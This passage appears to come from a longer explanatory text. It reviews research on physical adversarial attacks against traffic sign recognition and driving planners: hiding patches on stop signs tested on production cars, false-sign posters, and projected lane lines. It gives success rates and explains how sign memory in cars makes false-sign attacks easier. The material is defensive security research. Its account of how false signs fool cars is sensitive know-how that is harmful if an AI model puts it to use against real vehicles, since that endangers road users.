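Ningfei Wang and several of the same colleagues later studied the question in production cars. Their paper, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, appeared at a security conference in February 2025. They tested four of these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. To protect the manufacturers, they don't reveal which model they left out or which result belongs to which car. They informed the manufacturer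 of each car they tested.

The researchers reproduced three hiding attacks, published by Eykholt and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Jia and colleagues. They chose these because each had worked on physical signs against models other than the one used to design it, which matters because carmakers keep their networks secret. They designed each attack once against YOLO v5 and once against Faster R-CNN, for both a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign, then attached the printed patterns to the signs.

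The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. Each car started about 50 metres from the sign and drove towards it at 5 mph, the speed limit there. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which for a stop sign was before the car passed it. For a speed limit sign, it was as the car passed, because the cars show a new limit only when they are about halfway past the sign. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs in every run.

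| Car and function | Attack combinations tested | Combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 6 | 0 |
| Car 2, stop sign | 6 | 2 |
| Car 2, 25 mph limit | 6 | 0 |
| Car 3, 25 mph limit | 6 | 0 |
| Car 4, 25 mph limit | 6 | 0 |

The researchers tried each combination three times. Two worked every time, both against the second car's stop-sign function. These were Eykholt and colleagues' attack designed on Faster R-CNN and Zhao and colleagues' attack designed on YOLO v5. The other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks on unfamiliar models. Jia and colleagues' attack had the highest published rate, 89.8%, and had fooled one production car in their own tests, but it failed against all four cars here.

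The two averages measure slightly different things. The earlier papers mostly counted frames, while this study counted whole approaches to a sign. An attack that hides a sign in half the frames scores 50% by the first measure but may score zero by the second.

Three failures are also weak evidence about any single combination. By the formula used earlier for training runs, the true success rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. The researchers argue that a few more attempts would probably not have changed the results, since nothing varied between runs. More attempts would also have taken so long that the daylight would have changed. The pattern across all 30 combinations is much stronger evidence that these attacks do not generally transfer to production cars.

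None of the original teams had released their code, so some failures may be due to imperfect copies. On academic detectors, however, the copies were overall no weaker than the originals, with success rates of 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7%, against 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers.

The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it includes every car sold by the five brands, although the team tested only one model from each of four of those brands, and models of the same brand may have different software.

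### Cars that remember signs

The researchers suspected that the cars were storing signs in memory and tested this with a parked car. They held up a sign by the road ahead for one or three seconds, hid it, and waited for up to a minute. Then they drove past the place where it had been. Cars 2, 3 and 4 behaved every time as if the sign were still there, while Car 1 never did. An ordinary tracker usually drops an object within about three seconds of its disappearance, but these three cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location.

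With such a memory, one correct detection is enough to defeat a hiding attack, and one false detection is enough for an appearing attack to succeed. Suppose the car has m separate opportunities to detect a sign, and the attack succeeds at opportunity j with probability fⱼ. If the opportunities are independent, the chances of success for the whole approach are

hiding: f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

appearing: 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₘ)

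With ten opportunities and a 90% chance at each, a hiding attack succeeds about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). An appearing attack fails only if all ten attempts fail, which happens once in ten billion approaches. The table compares these rates with those under the majority vote that Lu and colleagues proposed, where the car displays a sign only after detecting it at six or more of the ten opportunities.

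| Attack's success at each opportunity | Hiding, with memory | Appearing, with memory | Hiding, majority vote | Appearing, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | almost 0% | 89% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 62% | 38% |
| 90% | 35% | almost 100% | 99.99% | 99.8% |

Memory gives much better protection against hidden signs than a vote does, but makes the car far easier to deceive with false ones.

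Real opportunities are not independent, because a pattern that works at one moment will probably work at the next. If success at one moment guaranteed success at all the others, both attacks would succeed 90% of the time. The hiding attack's actual chance of success is probably between 35% and 90%.

The researchers used the same reasoning to recalculate the success rates of the three hiding attacks against detectors whose weights the attacker knows. Eykholt and colleagues' rate fell from 56.8% of frames to 6.6% of approaches, Zhao and colleagues' from 87.1% to 45.1%, and Jia and colleagues' from 47.5% to 5.2%. Against unfamiliar detectors, the average fell from 39.1% to 12.6%.

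This calculation can also make an attack look less harmful than it is. Eykholt and colleagues' stickers were weakest between 5 and 10 metres from the sign, where they hid it in only 10% of frames, and that low rate makes the product much smaller. But a car at 25 mph needs about 10 metres to stop, even with hard braking. If it first detects the sign 7 metres away, the attack counts as a failure, although the car can no longer stop at the line.

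Low speed has a similar effect on the tests with real cars. The last 50 metres take 22 seconds at 5 mph, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph. If a car needs one second to memorise a sign, it gets about 22 chances at 5 mph and four at 25 mph. An attack with a 90% chance of blocking each one would hide the sign in about 10% of the slower approaches but 66% of the faster ones. Some of the 28 failed combinations might therefore work at normal road speeds.

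Memory also cannot explain all of the results. All six attacks on Car 1 failed even though it had no memory, and the only car that an attack fooled, Car 2, had one. The two successful patterns must have kept Car 2 from detecting the stop sign throughout a long, slow approach, so its stop-sign detector was probably much weaker than those in the other cars. The researchers do not know why, and call memory only one potential major factor.

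A manufacturer whose cars have such a memory needs a detector that is more robust to appearing attacks than to hiding attacks. If the detector has ten independent opportunities during an approach and a 20% chance of resisting a hiding attack at each one, the car still displays the real sign in 89% of approaches. If it has a 90% chance of resisting an appearing attack at each opportunity, the attacker still succeeds in 65% of approaches.

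An attack that makes a car misread one sign as another, such as a stop sign as a speed limit sign, also depends on how the car handles repeated readings. If the car keeps its first reading, the pattern has to work from far away, but if later readings replace earlier ones, it has to work close to the sign. The researchers did not test this.

### False signs on production cars

The tests by Ma and colleagues fit this reasoning. They made pictures that detectors classify as signs, printed them as posters 60 cm square, and drove two production cars past them ten times in each scenario, with the posters straight ahead or to one side. One picture imitated a 5 km/h speed limit and another a "children crossing" warning. A passenger in the back watched the dashboard and central screen. After each run, the team moved the car away from the site until its memory was clear.

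The false sign appeared on the display in 97% of runs, while the hiding attacks had a success rate of 6.67%. Memory may account for much of this difference, but the two studies used different cars and different attacks. Ma and colleagues also recorded what the car displayed, not whether it slowed down.

They tested the car's response in a simulator. Their false stop sign made the car stop needlessly in all ten runs, while pictures from three earlier attacks never did. Outdoors, the detector recognised one of the earlier pictures only from about 15 metres, and theirs from 30. A memory that turns one false detection into a displayed sign therefore won't always make a car brake, because the detection also has to come early enough.

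Defending against these pictures was difficult. One defence, which looks for suspicious patches and removes them, cut the attack's success rate to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of genuine signs. With another, the detector still found 97% of genuine signs, but the attack succeeded 83% of the time. Ma and colleagues suggest that detectors should rely more on the text on a sign. In their experiments, people relied mainly on the word "STOP", while detectors relied more on shape and colour.

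Maps probably played no part in the hiding tests, since no map would include a temporary sign on a rooftop parking lot. Of the 13 large brands that the 2025 study found to offer camera-based sign recognition, 12 mention only the camera in their manuals or on their websites, though they may use other sources too. Neither the hiding tests nor those of Ma and colleagues included a driverless taxi, which may combine more sources of information.

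### Driving systems that plan directly from pictures

Some newer driving systems use one network to plan a path from camera images, without a separate sign reader whose errors a later stage could correct. *Off the Rails* (2026) tests printed-style patches against such planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths against recorded drives. On one recording, a patch raised the collision rate from 16.7% to 33.3% for two planners. For one of them, DiffusionDrive, the share of paths that came dangerously close to a collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. The patches never sent a car off the road or into the wrong lane of traffic on that recording. The collision figures are not estimates for real roads, because drivers in the recorded traffic cannot brake or swerve in response.

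The attacker can also travel with the victim. In the physical tests in *Beyond Crash*, one small vehicle drives ahead of another and displays changing patterns to it on a phone screen. The screen can stay in view much longer than a sticker on a sign, which has only a few seconds to work. The simulated tests also record whether the victim runs red lights or stop signs on its way to the attacker's chosen destination.

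Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, cite the 2023 simulator study as a reason to test complete vehicles. They tested model cars travelling at one to two metres per second. When they projected false lane lines onto the track, the cars steered far off their normal course. Each car has a single camera, and its network's output goes almost directly to the steering, with no map or second sensor to check it against.
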